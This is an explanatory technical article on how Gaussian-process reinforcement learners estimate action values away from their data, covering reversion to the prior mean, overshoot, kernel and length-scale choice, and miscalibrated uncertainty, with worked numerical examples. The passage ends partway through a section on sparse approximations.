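# How Gaussian-process reinforcement learners estimate value outside their data, and how those estimates mislead agents

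## Gaussian-process value learning and queries outside the data

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns from rewards which actions to take. Many of its methods use a value function, an estimate of the long-run reward the agent can expect from taking a given action in a given situation. A Gaussian-process reinforcement learner computes that estimate by comparing the situation and action with those in its stored experience and predicting a value close to the values of similar ones. The same calculation also estimates how uncertain the prediction is.

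Researchers tend to use Gaussian processes where experience is expensive to collect. In *Heteroscedastic Gaussian Process Q-learning for Sample-Efficient Experimentation*, Bloor, Mowbray and colleagues (2026) work on automated laboratories, where every episode is a real chemical or biological experiment. The budget allows tens to hundreds of episodes, too few for deep neural networks. With so little data, the agent has never encountered most of the situations and actions it has to judge, so its estimates for them are extrapolations. Some of these are sound, but others reflect little more than the model's assumptions, and an agent that picks the action with the highest estimate may act on them anyway.

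### Values, policies and updates

The standard model of the task is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent observes a state $s$, takes an action $a$, receives a reward $r$ and arrives in a new state $s'$. The probabilities of the reward and the new state depend only on $s$ and $a$, not on anything earlier. A rule for choosing actions is a policy, and the agent looks for one with a high expected return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones discounted:

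$$D = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 that arrives three steps from now counts for 7.29. Tasks with a fixed number of steps, such as a batch experiment, do not need discounting.

The Q-function $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following a given policy from then on. Its input is a state-action pair and its output is the value of that pair. Values at successive steps have to agree with each other, which is the content of the Bellman equation:

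$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r + \gamma\, Q(s',a')\,\right]$$

Here $a'$ is the action that the policy takes in the next state.

The simplest way to use estimates of $Q$ is to act greedily, taking the action with the highest value. An epsilon-greedy agent does this except when, with a small probability $\varepsilon$, it takes a random action to keep exploring. Chiu and Huber (2022), in *Generalized Reinforcement Learning*, use softmax choice, in which probabilities change gradually with value. Each action's probability is proportional to $\exp(Q(s,a)/\tau)$, where $\tau$ is a "temperature". If two actions have values 2 and 1, the better one gets a probability of 0.73 at $\tau = 1$ and 0.98 at $\tau = 0.25$.

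The agent does not know the probabilities in the Bellman equation, so it learns $Q$ from what happens. After each step the SARSA algorithm, whose name spells out the sequence state, action, reward, state, action, makes the correction

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\,r + \gamma\, Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\right]$$

with a learning rate $\alpha$. The quantity $r + \gamma Q(s',a')$ is the Bellman target. Only the reward in it is an observation; the rest is the learner's own earlier estimate, and training on such targets goes by the name of bootstrapping. Q-learning uses the same update but puts $\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$, the highest estimate at the next state, in place of $Q(s',a')$. SARSA therefore learns the value of the policy that the agent is following. Q-learning aims at the value of the best policy, and it can learn from data that a different policy produced.

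An online learner gathers data while it learns, so its current estimates affect which data it gathers next. An offline learner cannot gather more data and, in the setting of *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), must find a good policy using only a fixed set of trajectories collected by an unknown "behaviour policy".

### Gaussian-process regression

A learner can store values in a table with one entry per state-action pair when there are few pairs. When states or actions vary continuously, as temperatures, positions and feed rates do, it needs a function that generalizes from pairs it has seen to pairs it has not. A Gaussian process (GP) is a probability distribution over such functions in which the values at any finite set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution (see the tutorial by Broderick, 2026). A prior mean and a kernel specify a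 GP. The prior mean is the value the GP predicts before it has any relevant data, and the kernel $k(x,x')$ sets how strongly the values at inputs $x$ and $x'$ vary together. For a Q-function, each input $x$ is a state-action pair, written as a list of numbers.

The squared-exponential kernel is a common choice:

$$k(x,x') = \sigma_f^2 \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2}\sum_j \frac{(x_j - x'_j)^2}{\ell_j^2}\right)$$

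The signal variance $\sigma_f^2$ is the GP's uncertainty about the value at any single input before it has data. Each length-scale $\ell_j$ is the distance along dimension $j$ over which the values at two inputs remain meaningfully correlated.

Suppose the learner has stored $n$ pairs $X$ with labels $y$, and each label equals the true value plus random noise of variance $\sigma^2$. Let $K$ be the $n \times n$ matrix of kernel values among the stored pairs. With a prior mean of zero, the posterior mean and posterior variance at a new pair $x_*$ are

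$$\mu(x_*) = k(x_*,X)\,(K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} y$$

$$v(x_*) = k(x_*,x_*) - k(x_*,X)\,(K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} k(X,x_*)$$

The mean is a weighted sum of the stored labels. The weights depend on how similar $x_*$ is to each stored pair and on how much the stored pairs duplicate one another. The variance is the prior variance minus the amount that the data explain.

Suppose the memory holds a single pair with label 5, the signal variance is 4 and the noise variance is 1. At the stored pair, the posterior mean is $4/(4+1) \times 5 = 4$ and the variance is 0.8. The mean is below 5 because the label is noisy and the prior mean is zero. One length-scale away, the kernel falls to 2.43, the mean is also 2.43 and the variance rises to 2.82. Farther out, the mean continues to fall towards zero.

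How far a record influences predictions therefore depends on the length-scale. Length-scales near zero correspond to functions that oscillate quickly, and large ones to functions that change slowly, according to *Gaussian process regression* in the documentation for the statistical language Stan. If one input is a car's speed, a length-scale of 5 km/h makes a record at 50 km/h almost useless for predicting the value at 70 km/h. A length-scale of 50 km/h gives the values at those two speeds a prior correlation of 0.92.

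Practitioners usually let the data pick. Deisenroth, Rasmussen and Peters (2009), in *Gaussian process dynamic programming*, choose the kernel's parameters by maximising the marginal likelihood, the probability that the GP assigns to the labels:

$$\log p(y \mid X) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,y^\top (K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1} y \;-\; \tfrac{1}{2}\log\left|K+\sigma^2 I\right| \;-\; \tfrac{n}{2}\log 2\pi$$

The first term rewards a good fit and the second penalises complexity. A very short length-scale can fit every small variation in the labels, but it spreads the prior over so many functions that the labels become improbable. The search can end in a local optimum. The score depends only on the stored labels, so applying the fitted length-scale outside the data means assuming that it still describes the value function there.

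The formulas separate two things that are both commonly called uncertainty. Engel, Mannor and Meir (2005), in *Reinforcement learning with Gaussian processes*, distinguish "intrinsic" randomness, which remains even if the agent knows the decision process exactly, from "extrinsic" uncertainty, which comes from not knowing the process. Roulette has intrinsic randomness because its results vary even though the odds are public. If a slot machine that nobody has played pays the same sum every time, the uncertainty about its value is entirely extrinsic. *Sample Efficient Active Algorithms for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise separates the noise variance $\sigma^2$ from the posterior standard deviation, and uses the latter to decide where to collect new samples. More data reduce only the extrinsic part. In the example above, ten labels at the same pair reduce the posterior variance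 to about 0.10, but an eleventh label would still vary around the true value with variance 1.

The training time for exact regression grows with the cube of the number of stored pairs. To limit this, Engel and colleagues keep a "dictionary" of representative states and add a state only when the kernel cannot reconstruct it closely enough from those already there.

### Where the labels come from

Regression requires labels, but the agent cannot observe a value when it acts, because a value is an expectation over future rewards. GP value learners differ mainly in how they work around this problem.

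Engel, Mannor and Meir (2003), in *Bayes Meets Bellman*, introduced Gaussian-process temporal differences (GPTD), which dispense with value labels altogether. Each observed reward serves as a noisy measurement of the difference between two successive values:

$$R(s_i) = V(s_i) - \gamma V(s_{i+1}) + \text{noise}$$

Here $V(s)$ is the value of a state under the agent's policy. The original model is strictly correct only if transitions are deterministic. The 2005 paper extends it to random transitions and proves that, for a complete episode, it gives the same result as ordinary GP regression on the discounted returns the agent collected. It also applies the method to state-action pairs, under the name GPSARSA.

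Most of the others build labels out of their own current estimates. Rasmussen and Kuss, in *Gaussian Processes in Reinforcement Learning*, learn the dynamics with one set of GPs and represent the value function with another. They lay a grid of support points over the state space, solve the Bellman equation at those points under the learned dynamics, improve the policy greedily and repeat until the values settle. The dynamic programming of Deisenroth and colleagues works backwards from the final step. A GP fitted to the values at one step predicts the value of each successor state, and that prediction plus the immediate cost becomes a label for the step before. (They minimise cost where the others maximise reward, so "best" there means lowest.)

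GPQ, introduced by Chowdhary, Liu and colleagues in *Off-policy reinforcement learning with Gaussian processes* (2014), places a GP directly on the Q-function and can learn from data generated by another policy. A later, related method is the heteroscedastic GP Q-learning of Bloor and colleagues, in which the noise can differ from label to label. They treat each Bellman target as a noisy measurement of $Q$ and show that the best learning rate is then the Kalman gain, which is the posterior covariance between the pair being updated and the measured pair, divided by the sum of the measured pair's variance and the noise variance. In the one-label example, the gain is 0.8 at the stored pair and 0.49 one length-scale away. Unlike a tabular update, which changes one entry, this update moves the estimate at every pair within reach of the kernel, including pairs the agent has never tried.

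| Learner | Work | The GP predicts | Training labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTD | Engel and colleagues, 2003; Engel and colleagues, 2005 | Value of a state | Observed rewards, as differences between successive values |
| GPSARSA | Engel and colleagues, 2005 | Value of a state-action pair | The same, along the actions actually taken |
| GP policy iteration | Rasmussen and Kuss, 2004 | Value of a state | Solutions of the Bellman equation under learned dynamics |
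| GP dynamic programming | Deisenroth and colleagues, 2009 | Value of a state, and of each action at a support state | Immediate cost plus the GP's prediction for the next state |
| GPQ | Chowdhary and colleagues, 2014 | Value of a state-action pair | Q-learning targets |
| RF-SARSA | Chiu and Huber, 2011, extended 2022 | "Fitness" of a state-action pair | Q-values from a SARSA learner underneath |
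| Heteroscedastic GP Q-learning | Bloor and colleagues, 2026 | Value of a state-action pair at each time step | Reward plus the highest predicted value at the next state, each with its own noise variance |

"Fitness" in the table means a value estimate, so whatever holds for a GP's value estimates away from the data holds for fitness values too. Chiu and Huber define the fitness function as a value function over state-action pairs and train it on ordinary SARSA estimates of long-term reward. They speak of how well a state and an action "bond", and store each experience as a "particle", which is a state-action pair together with its fitness value. The input is richer than in a textbook Q-function because actions are described by adjustable parameters. In their navigation example, a move has a length and a direction, and each of twelve clock directions tolerates an error of 15 degrees either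 way.

This section is about GPs that predict values. Many GP agents instead model the dynamics and plan with the learned model. For example, *No-Regret Thompson Sampling for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Bayrooti, Vakili and colleagues, 2025) places GPs on rewards and transitions.

### Pairs outside the data

The formula for the posterior mean returns a number for any input $x_*$, even one far from the stored pairs. An out-of-distribution (OOD) state-action pair is one unlike those in the data. The state may be new, the action may be new, or the two may never have occurred together.

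For a driver who has practised for years on dry roads, braking on black ice is a familiar action in a new state. Pulling the handbrake at full speed on a dry road is a new action in a familiar state. If the driver has also spent many hours on motorways and reversed into hundreds of parking spaces, reversing on a motorway for the first time is a new combination of a familiar state and a familiar action. This last case is the easiest to miss because the state and the action each have plenty of precedents when checked separately.

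The kernel determines whether a GP treats a new pairing of a familiar state and a familiar action as far from its data. Engel and colleagues multiply a kernel for states by a kernel for actions, and a squared-exponential kernel over the combined state and action vector factorises in the same way. If either factor is near zero, the product is too, so reversing on a motorway resembles neither motorway driving nor parking. But not every kernel falls to zero. For a maze in which the agent can step in any direction, Engel and colleagues use an action kernel that equals 1 for identical directions and falls only to a constant $b$, between 0 and 1, for opposite ones. With $b$ at 0.5, steps north and south from the same place always have half the similarity of two identical steps, so evidence about one affects the value estimate for the other. That may be reasonable in an open field, but it is a poor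 assumption beside a wall.

State-action pairs almost never repeat exactly in continuous spaces, so offline methods often use a frequency threshold to decide what counts as "in the data". *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* defines a state's behavioural support as the set of actions whose share of the data at that state exceeds a small cut-off. *Bayesian transfer for offline Q-learning with multi-task Gaussian processes* (2026) restricts its Bellman targets to a similar set and assumes that the set is nonempty at every state the learner meets. This assumption excludes the driver on black ice, because a state with no data has no supported actions.

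A pair's frequency in the data matters only as a proxy for whether the data suffice to infer its value. The pair is supported if they do, even if it never appears in the data. For example, records of braking at 50 and 52 km/h are enough to infer the value of braking at 51. A pair can also appear in the data but lack support, for instance when it led to a state from which no record continues, so most of its value has to come from an estimate.

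Agents routinely query unsupported state-action pairs. Chiu and Huber's navigating agent needs twelve predictions to choose among twelve directions, but after one visit to a place it has a record of only one direction there. They call the other eleven hypothetical particles, and they expect the GP to supply a policy even for unexplored regions, provided sufficiently correlated experience lies nearby. With continuous actions, the agent may run a numerical optimiser over the whole action space, and the optimiser moves towards high predicted values whether or not any stored pair is close. Bloor and colleagues' convergence proof assumes that visits cover a whole region with at least some minimum density, because the greedy policy evaluates the posterior mean at pairs never visited and the mean must therefore be accurate throughout the region. An online agent that follows a bad prediction collects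 a reward that can correct it, but an offline learner collects no new rewards, so the error stays in its value function and may affect other estimates.

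## What the predicted value becomes away from the data

Far from every stored pair, a Gaussian process with a typical kernel predicts its prior mean, whatever the stored values were. Just past the edge of the data, its prediction can rise above the highest value the agent has ever recorded. Both effects follow from the formula for the posterior mean. In *Regression*, a chapter of their 2006 textbook *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning*, Rasmussen and Williams rewrite it as a sum of kernels, one centred on each stored input. With a prior mean $m(x)$ that need not be zero, the sum is

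$$\mu(x_*) = m(x_*) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i\, k(x_i, x_*), \qquad \alpha = (K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}\,(y - m(X))$$

The coefficients $\alpha_i$ depend on the stored pairs and their labels but not on the query $x_*$. Each stored pair therefore contributes a bump of fixed height, positive or negative, and the prediction is the prior mean plus the sum of these bumps at $x_*$.

### The return to the prior mean

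A kernel is stationary if it depends only on the difference between two inputs. The squared-exponential kernel is stationary and also decays with distance, falling to 61% of its zero-distance value at one length-scale, 14% at two and 1.1% at three. Far from the data, every term in the sum shrinks with the kernel, and the predicted value approaches $m(x_*)$.

In *Reinforcement Learning via Gaussian Processes with Neural Network Dual Kernels*, Goumiri, Priest and Schneider (2020) fitted GPs to 11 noisy observations of a simulated machine, at inputs between 0.1 and 4, and extended the predictions to an input of 9. The machine's true output kept rising, but the predicted mean under a squared-exponential kernel returned to the prior mean of zero. Duvenaud's *The Kernel Cookbook* gives a rule of thumb that this kernel can't be expected to extrapolate more than about one length-scale from the data.

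The return to the prior mean matters because an agent compares that value with recorded ones when it chooses an action. Suppose an agent can take actions 0, 1, 2 and 3 in some state and has tried only action 0. The prior mean is 0, the signal variance is 100, and the noise variance and length-scale are both 1.

| Stored value of action 0 | Prediction, action 0 | Prediction, action 1 | Prediction, action 2 | Prediction, action 3 |
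|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | −9.90 | −6.01 | −1.34 | −0.11 |
| +10 | 9.90 | 6.01 | 1.34 | 0.11 |

If the stored value is −10, a greedy agent takes action 3, the one least like anything it has tried, but if the stored value is +10, it repeats action 0. Softmax selection favors the same actions. At a temperature of 1, it gives action 3 a probability of 0.77 in the first case and action 0 a probability of 0.98 in the second. In both cases, the agent has no evidence about action 3 and predicts a value close to zero for it because someone chose a prior mean of zero.

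A prior mean of zero is therefore optimistic in a task that penalizes every step and pessimistic in a task with positive rewards. The mountain-car problem, in which an underpowered car must first back up one slope to gain enough speed to climb the other, has been set up both ways. A common version gives a reward of −1 for every step until the car reaches the goal. All true values are then negative, so an untried action with a predicted value of zero looks better than anything the car could achieve. Goumiri and colleagues instead use a reward with a narrow positive peak at the target that is almost zero elsewhere. Zero is then about the worst value possible, so predicting it for untried actions does not draw the agent to them.

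Designers can easily regard two such reward schemes as equivalent, because in a task that never ends, adding a constant $c$ to every reward adds $c/(1-\gamma)$ to every true value and leaves the best policy unchanged. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a steady reward of 1 per step gives a value of 10, and a steady reward of −1 gives a value of −10. Subtracting 2 from every reward moves the agent from the second row of the table to the first, so it abandons an action it would otherwise have repeated, even though the best policy is the same.

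One remedy is to estimate a constant prior mean from the data, as Duvenaud recommends. The prediction for a distant action is then roughly the average of the stored values, and it no longer depends on where the reward scale has its zero. But a greedy agent will still prefer an untried action to any recorded one with a below-average value, and with only one record in memory, all four actions in the example tie.

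The prior mean can also vary with the input. In *Nuclear-physics-guided Gaussian Processes*, Rozalén Sarmiento, Kochankovski and colleagues (2026) use approximate physical models as prior means for three problems, including predicting the masses of atomic nuclei. They find that this makes extrapolation substantially more reliable than generic priors do, and that the mean function is the most important part of the prior. A value learner could similarly use the known value of a simple controller as its prior mean. Away from the data, its predictions would then be only as accurate as that prior mean.

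*Empirical Gaussian Processes* (2026) estimates both the prior mean and the kernel from earlier datasets of the same kind. On atmospheric data, the method's error was 21% lower than that of a kernel designed by an expert. However, it needs a collection of past datasets, and the researchers had to add a special inference scheme to prevent overconfidence where the historical data run out. In *Conservative Value Priors*, Valdettaro, Li and Faisal (2026) instead set the prior mean low, so that an action needs supporting evidence to receive a high value estimate.

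### Overshoot at the edge of the data

With two or more stored values, the mean does not simply slide from the last one back to the prior. Suppose the memory holds a value of 0 at input 0 and a value of 10 at input 1, both without noise. The length-scale is 1 and the prior mean is 0. (The signal variance cancels out of the mean when there is no noise.) The posterior mean is

$$\mu(x) = -9.6\,e^{-x^2/2} + 15.8\,e^{-(x-1)^2/2}$$

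The predicted value passes through both stored values but keeps rising after the second. It reaches about 11.0 near input 1.4, then falls to 8.3 at input 2 and 2.0 at input 3. On the other side of the data, it drops to −3.8 near input −0.8 before returning to zero. If the inputs are actions, a greedy agent picks one near 1.4 that it has never tried, because the predicted value there exceeds every value in its memory.

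The negative coefficient causes the overshoot. The bump centred on input 1 is wide enough that it alone would raise the prediction at input 0 to 9.6. The stored value there is 0, so a negative bump must subtract 9.6 at that input. At input 1 the positive bump is level at its peak, but the negative bump is still fading, so their sum keeps rising past input 1 until the positive bump falls faster than the negative one fades.

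In terms of the labels, the same prediction at input 1.4 is 1.10 times the label at input 1, minus 0.29 times the label at input 0, plus 0.19 times the prior mean. Because the label at input 0 has a negative weight, a worse result there makes an untried action on the other side of the data look better. If the value at input 0 had been −10 instead of 0, the prediction at 1.4 would have been 13.9 instead of 11.0. This is a reasonable inference for a smooth function, since a steep climb between two points probably continues a little way past the second, but a bad one if there is a wall just past the second point.

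A longer length-scale makes the overshoot larger. At a length-scale of 2, the mean in this example peaks at 16.0, near input 2.3. Noise makes the overshoot smaller, and Rasmussen and Williams show in *Regression* that the negative weights shrink as the noise variance grows. With the length-scale back at 1 and a noise variance one tenth of the signal variance, the mean peaks at only 9.4, below the highest label. The peak is still near input 1.3, however, and the prediction at input 1 is now 8.7, so the greedy agent still moves past the edge of its data.

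Simpler methods that also rely on similarity do not overshoot. Nearest-neighbour prediction copies the label of the closest data point, so it gives 10 for every input above 0.5. Kernel averaging, also called the Nadaraya–Watson estimator, weights each label by its similarity to the query and divides by the total similarity. With the same kernel, it predicts 6.2 at input 1, 7.1 at input 1.4 and 9.2 at input 3. Its weights are never negative and always sum to one, so its predictions always stay within the range of the labels. In GP regression, the weights can be negative and need not sum to one, so calling it "a similarity-weighted average" is misleading.

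A prediction can stay within the observed range without being cautious. Both simpler methods still predict 10 at input 100 because they have no prior to return to. Decision trees that predict a constant in each region have the same flaw. *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees* (2026) addresses it by attaching a GP to each region and shifting the prediction from the region's average to the GP's mean as the input moves away from the data. Far from the data, the prediction returns to the GP's prior mean.

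### How the choice of kernel changes extrapolation

The predicted value returns to the prior mean when the kernel decays with distance, but not all kernels do. In the table below, only the kernel changes, and the two stored values are still 0 at input 0 and 10 at input 1. All length-scales are 1, the periodic kernel has a period of 4, and the linear and quadratic kernels are $1 + xx'$ and $(1 + xx')^2$.

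| Kernel | Prediction at 1.4 | Prediction at 3 | Prediction at 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared-exponential | 11.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Matérn, ν = 3/2 | 9.1 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| Exponential (Matérn, ν = 1/2) | 6.7 | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| Linear | 14.0 | 30.0 | 90.0 |
| Quadratic | 15.9 | 50.0 | 330.0 |
| Periodic | 8.7 | 0.0 | 10.0 |

If rewards never exceed 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.9, no state-action pair can be worth more than 10. Any entry above 10 in the table is therefore impossible, but standard GP regression does not enforce this limit.

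The Matérn kernels are a family with an extra parameter, ν, that controls smoothness. As Rasmussen and Williams (2006), in *Covariance Functions*, explain, functions drawn from a GP with ν = 1/2 are continuous but very rough, and the family approaches the squared-exponential kernel as ν grows. For ν = 3/2 the kernel is

$$k(r) = \sigma_f^2\left(1 + \frac{\sqrt{3}\,r}{\ell}\right)\exp\left(-\frac{\sqrt{3}\,r}{\ell}\right)$$

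where $r$ is the distance between the inputs. Rougher kernels put less trust in trends. With ν = 3/2 the mean in the example overshoots only to about 10.1, just past input 1. With ν = 1/2 it does not overshoot at all, because beyond the last stored input the prediction depends on the last label alone.

Karvonen and Oates (2026), in *Why not to use the Gaussian kernel*, argue that nobody should use the squared-exponential (or "Gaussian") kernel by default, although software packages such as scikit-learn still do. Using it means assuming that a function's values in any small neighbourhood determine the whole function. For a robot, the values recorded on one patch of floor would determine the values beyond the top of the stairs. Karvonen and Oates recommend a Matérn kernel with ν of 3/2 or 5/2 when there is no real prior information. Their main complaint concerns the posterior variance, but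 predicted values also overshoot less with a Matérn kernel, which is a reason to use one in value learning.

With a linear or polynomial kernel, predictions do not return to the prior mean away from the data. A GP with a linear kernel is Bayesian linear regression, so its predictions continue in a straight line, and a greedy agent with a continuous action will choose the end of the permitted range where the line is highest. Rasmussen and Williams call the polynomial kernel "a rather strange choice" for regression because its prior variance grows so quickly with distance from the origin. Goumiri and colleagues tested kernels derived from very wide neural networks, which are also non-stationary. On the simulated machine, these kernels predicted the output far from the data more accurately than the squared-exponential kernel did. The researchers warn against concluding that such kernels are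 better in general, since the kernels' assumptions happened to suit the example.

The periodic kernel is stationary but does not decay with distance. In the table, it predicts 10 at input 9 because 9 is two periods from 1. This prediction would be correct if the input were the angle of a rotating joint, but would have no basis for a position along a corridor.

Wilson and Adams (2013), in *Gaussian Process Kernels for Pattern Discovery and Extrapolation*, measured how much the choice of kernel matters on real data. They trained zero-mean GPs on the first 200 months of the atmospheric carbon dioxide record from Mauna Loa in Hawaii and tested them on the next 301. All the kernels gave essentially the same predictions within the training months. Over the test months, the mean squared error was about 1,200 for the squared-exponential, Matérn and periodic kernels and 9.5 for the paper's new spectral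 mixture kernel. On monthly airline passenger numbers, the errors were 43,000 for the squared-exponential kernel, 37,000 for the Matérn and 460 for the spectral mixture. The Matérn kernel's predictions matched the training months almost perfectly, then moved quickly to the prior mean.

For a single input, the spectral mixture kernel is

$$k(\tau) = \sum_{q} w_q \exp(-2\pi^2\tau^2 v_q)\cos(2\pi\tau\mu_q)$$

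where $\tau$ is the difference between two inputs. Each component is a wave with period $1/\mu_q$, and the correlation it describes fades over a distance proportional to $1/\sqrt{v_q}$. Maximising the marginal likelihood sets both. If $v_q$ is tiny, the wave persists far beyond the data, though the prediction does eventually return to the prior mean. The cosine also lets the kernel become negative, so that a high value at one input implies a low value at another. Wilson and Adams argue that this can be essential for extrapolating patterns.

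These results do not show that a value learner should adopt the spectral mixture kernel. Wilson and Adams compared it with standard kernels used one at a time, not with a hand-built sum of trend and seasonal kernels, which would have been a stronger baseline. Both series also kept following their earlier patterns during the test period. But a value function can change abruptly where a wall or a drop begins, and the values recorded in the middle of a room contain no pattern that would predict the change. More generally, a close fit to the stored values is weak evidence that a kernel suits the space outside them, since kernels that agreed on the training data differed more than a hundredfold in error beyond it.

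For state-action pairs, the designer also has to choose how to combine similarity between states with similarity between actions. The designer can multiply the two kernels, as Engel and colleagues do, or add them. Duvenaud compares the product to AND and the sum to OR, since the sum is high if either kernel is. This choice determines the value the GP predicts for reversing on a motorway. Suppose the recorded, noise-free values are 10 for driving forwards on a motorway, 5 for driving forwards in a car park and 8 for reversing in a car park. If similarity is low both between the two places and between the two directions, a product kernel gives reversing on the motorway a value near the prior mean of 0.

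A sum kernel assumes that value is the sum of a part due to the state and a part due to the action. Reversing was worth 3 more than driving forwards in the car park, so the model adds the same 3 on the motorway and predicts 13 for reversing there, the highest of the four values. The product kernel avoids this mistake only because it predicts about 0, which is a low value here. If every value were 20 lower, as might happen with a penalty for each step, it would still predict about 0, and reversing on the motorway would again look best.

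A kernel with zero covariance between distinct pairs is the opposite extreme from one that generalizes widely. Valdettaro and colleagues point out that it turns the GP into a table. In ordinary regression on labels, every pair outside the memory then keeps exactly the prior mean, however close it is to a stored pair.

### Length-scales that hide novelty

A GP with a separate length-scale for each input can learn to ignore some of them, a technique known as automatic relevance determination. If a length-scale is very large, the covariance becomes almost independent of the corresponding input, according to the lecture slides of LMU's *Introduction to Machine Learning*. This is useful within the data because it discards inputs that make no difference, but outside the data it can keep the predicted value from returning to the prior mean where the agent needs it to.

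Suppose a braking controller has records from roads at 15 to 25 °C, and temperature had no visible effect on the value of braking within that range. Fitting the GP might then give temperature a length-scale of 200 degrees. For a road at −5 °C, 25 degrees below the middle of the records, the temperature factor in the kernel is 0.99, so the GP predicts almost the same value for braking on ice as for braking on a dry summer road. With a length-scale of 10 degrees, the factor would be 0.04 and the prediction would be close to the prior mean.

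The problem is worse if an input never varied. If every record comes from a road at 20 °C, all the temperature differences used to compute the matrix $K$ are zero, and the marginal likelihood is the same for every temperature length-scale. Unless the designer has put a prior on that length-scale, the search leaves it at its starting value, so a default setting in the software determines whether the GP distinguishes ice from dry asphalt.

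Fitted length-scales can also be too short. Duvenaud warns that the smallest wiggle in a function usually determines the fitted length-scale, even if the function is smooth everywhere else. A sharp drop in value at the edge of a platform can therefore shorten the position length-scale for the whole floor. The mean then falls back to the prior in the gaps between records, where the agent could safely have interpolated. If the length-scale stays longer, the mean may instead oscillate around the drop, an effect called ringing. Duvenaud says that a fitted length-scale that keeps shrinking as more data arrive is a sign that the kernel does not suit the function.

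## What the predicted uncertainty shows and when it is too small

A Gaussian process predicts a standard deviation along with each value, which can show an agent that an estimate is little more than a guess. In the earlier example, the agent has tried only action 0 out of four, and the prior standard deviation is 10. The posterior standard deviation is about 1.0 at action 0, 8.0 at action 1, 9.9 at action 2 and back at the prior level of 10.0 at action 3.

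These four standard deviations are the same whether action 0 earned −10, +10 or 1,000. The posterior variance depends on the stored pairs, the kernel and the noise variance, but not on the labels. If the kernel and noise variance are fixed, it measures only how well the data cover a pair, and strange labels don't change it. For example, if ten records of action 0 alternate between −50 and +50, a GP with an assumed noise variance of 1 still has a standard deviation of only 0.3 there.

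Surprising labels change the variance only when the learner refits the kernel or the noise. Ober, Rasmussen and van der Wilk (2021), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, derive the signal variance that maximises the marginal likelihood. If the noise variance is a fixed fraction $\rho$ of the signal variance, and $\hat K$ is the kernel matrix for a signal variance of 1, the optimum is

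$$\hat\sigma_f^2 = \frac{1}{n}\, y^\top (\hat K + \rho I)^{-1} y$$

With $\rho$ at 0.01, a single stored value of 10 gives a signal variance of 99, close to the 100 used in the example. A single stored value of 100 gives 9,900, which raises the standard deviation at action 3 to nearly 100. The increase applies everywhere, so a crash in one corner of a room also raises the GP's uncertainty about every distant corner.

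Refitting can also reduce the predicted uncertainty to zero. If every label equals the prior mean, the fitted signal variance is zero. For example, a robot that earns a reward only at its goal, and has never reached it, has stored only zeros. Unless the software enforces a minimum signal variance, the refitted GP predicts zero for every untried action, with a standard deviation of zero.

### Length-scales fitted to too little data

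The agent cannot estimate the length-scale from a single record, but the chosen length-scale determines how quickly the uncertainty grows with distance from that record. If the length-scale in the example is 10 instead of 1, the standard deviation at action 3 falls from 10.0 to 3.1, even though the agent has no more data.

Many records can be nearly as uninformative if they are clustered, as in the braking example. With the fitted temperature length-scale of 200 degrees, knowing the exact value of braking at 20 °C reduces the standard deviation on ice at −5 °C to at most 12% of its prior level. With a length-scale of 10 degrees, it would be 99.9%. The long length-scale therefore makes the model apply the summer road's value to ice with little added uncertainty.

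Capone, Lederer and Hirche (2021), in *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications*, measured how often this kind of misfit makes a GP overconfident. They fitted GPs to four real data sets and counted the test labels that fell more than $\sqrt 2$ standard deviations from the prediction. If the errors were Gaussian with the predicted standard deviation, about 16% of the labels would fall that far away. The rate was 4% for wine quality, but 41% for Boston house prices with 50 training points and 98% for the Sarcos robot-arm data with 850.

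The Sarcos figure probably overstates the problem. The formula that Capone and colleagues give compares noisy test labels with the GP's standard deviation for the noise-free function. With more data, that standard deviation shrinks but the label noise does not, so noise alone can produce violations. However, Capone and colleagues split each data set at random, so these violations arose without any shift between training and test data.

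To correct this, they find a range that contains the true length-scales with high probability and use the standard deviation given by the shortest ones. This cut the Sarcos rate to 8% and the Boston rate to 19%. They also tested the method on a simulated robot arm whose controller had only 10 training points. Over 100 simulations, this method kept the tracking error within its target, while an ordinary GP and one that averaged over many plausible length-scales did not.

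### The wrong smoothness

A kernel can be too smooth even with the right length-scale. *Convergence Guarantees for Gaussian Process Means With Misspecified Likelihoods and Smoothness* (Wynne, Briol and Girolami, 2020) uses the term "smoothness misspecification" for a GP mean that is too rough or too smooth for its target. The kernel's smoothness can also have an extreme effect on the variance. Suppose the memory holds five noise-free values at inputs 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and the kernel has a length-scale of 1 and a prior standard deviation of 10. At input 1.25, the predicted standard deviation is 0.09 under the squared-exponential kernel and 6.3 under the exponential kernel.

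The squared-exponential figure follows from the assumption that Karvonen and Oates object to, under which five exact values tightly constrain the function just past the last one. If there is a wall at input 1.1, the prediction may be wrong by a hundred standard deviations. The exponential kernel assumes so little about the function that its uncertainty returns to its prior level almost immediately, but this also leaves the agent unsure in places where it could safely have extrapolated.

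### Approximations that lose the variance

Exact GP regression becomes too slow for a long-running agent, so many systems summarise the records through a smaller set of inducing points $Z$. The subset-of-regressors approximation replaces the kernel with

$$q(x,x') = k(x,Z)\,K_{ZZ}^{-1}\,k(Z,x')$$

where $K_{ZZ}$ is the kernel matrix among the inducing points. This turns the GP into a weighted sum of kernels centred on those points. With a kernel that decays, every term is close to zero far from all of them, whatever the weights. All the functions in the model then agree there, and the variance goes to zero exactly where it should be largest.

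Two other approximations, the deterministic training conditional (DTC) and the fully independent training conditional (FITC), add the missing variance $k(x,x) - q(x,x)$ back to each prediction. The table shows the standard deviations for the four-action example with a single inducing point at action 0. DTC and FITC match the exact GP here because the only record is also at action 0.

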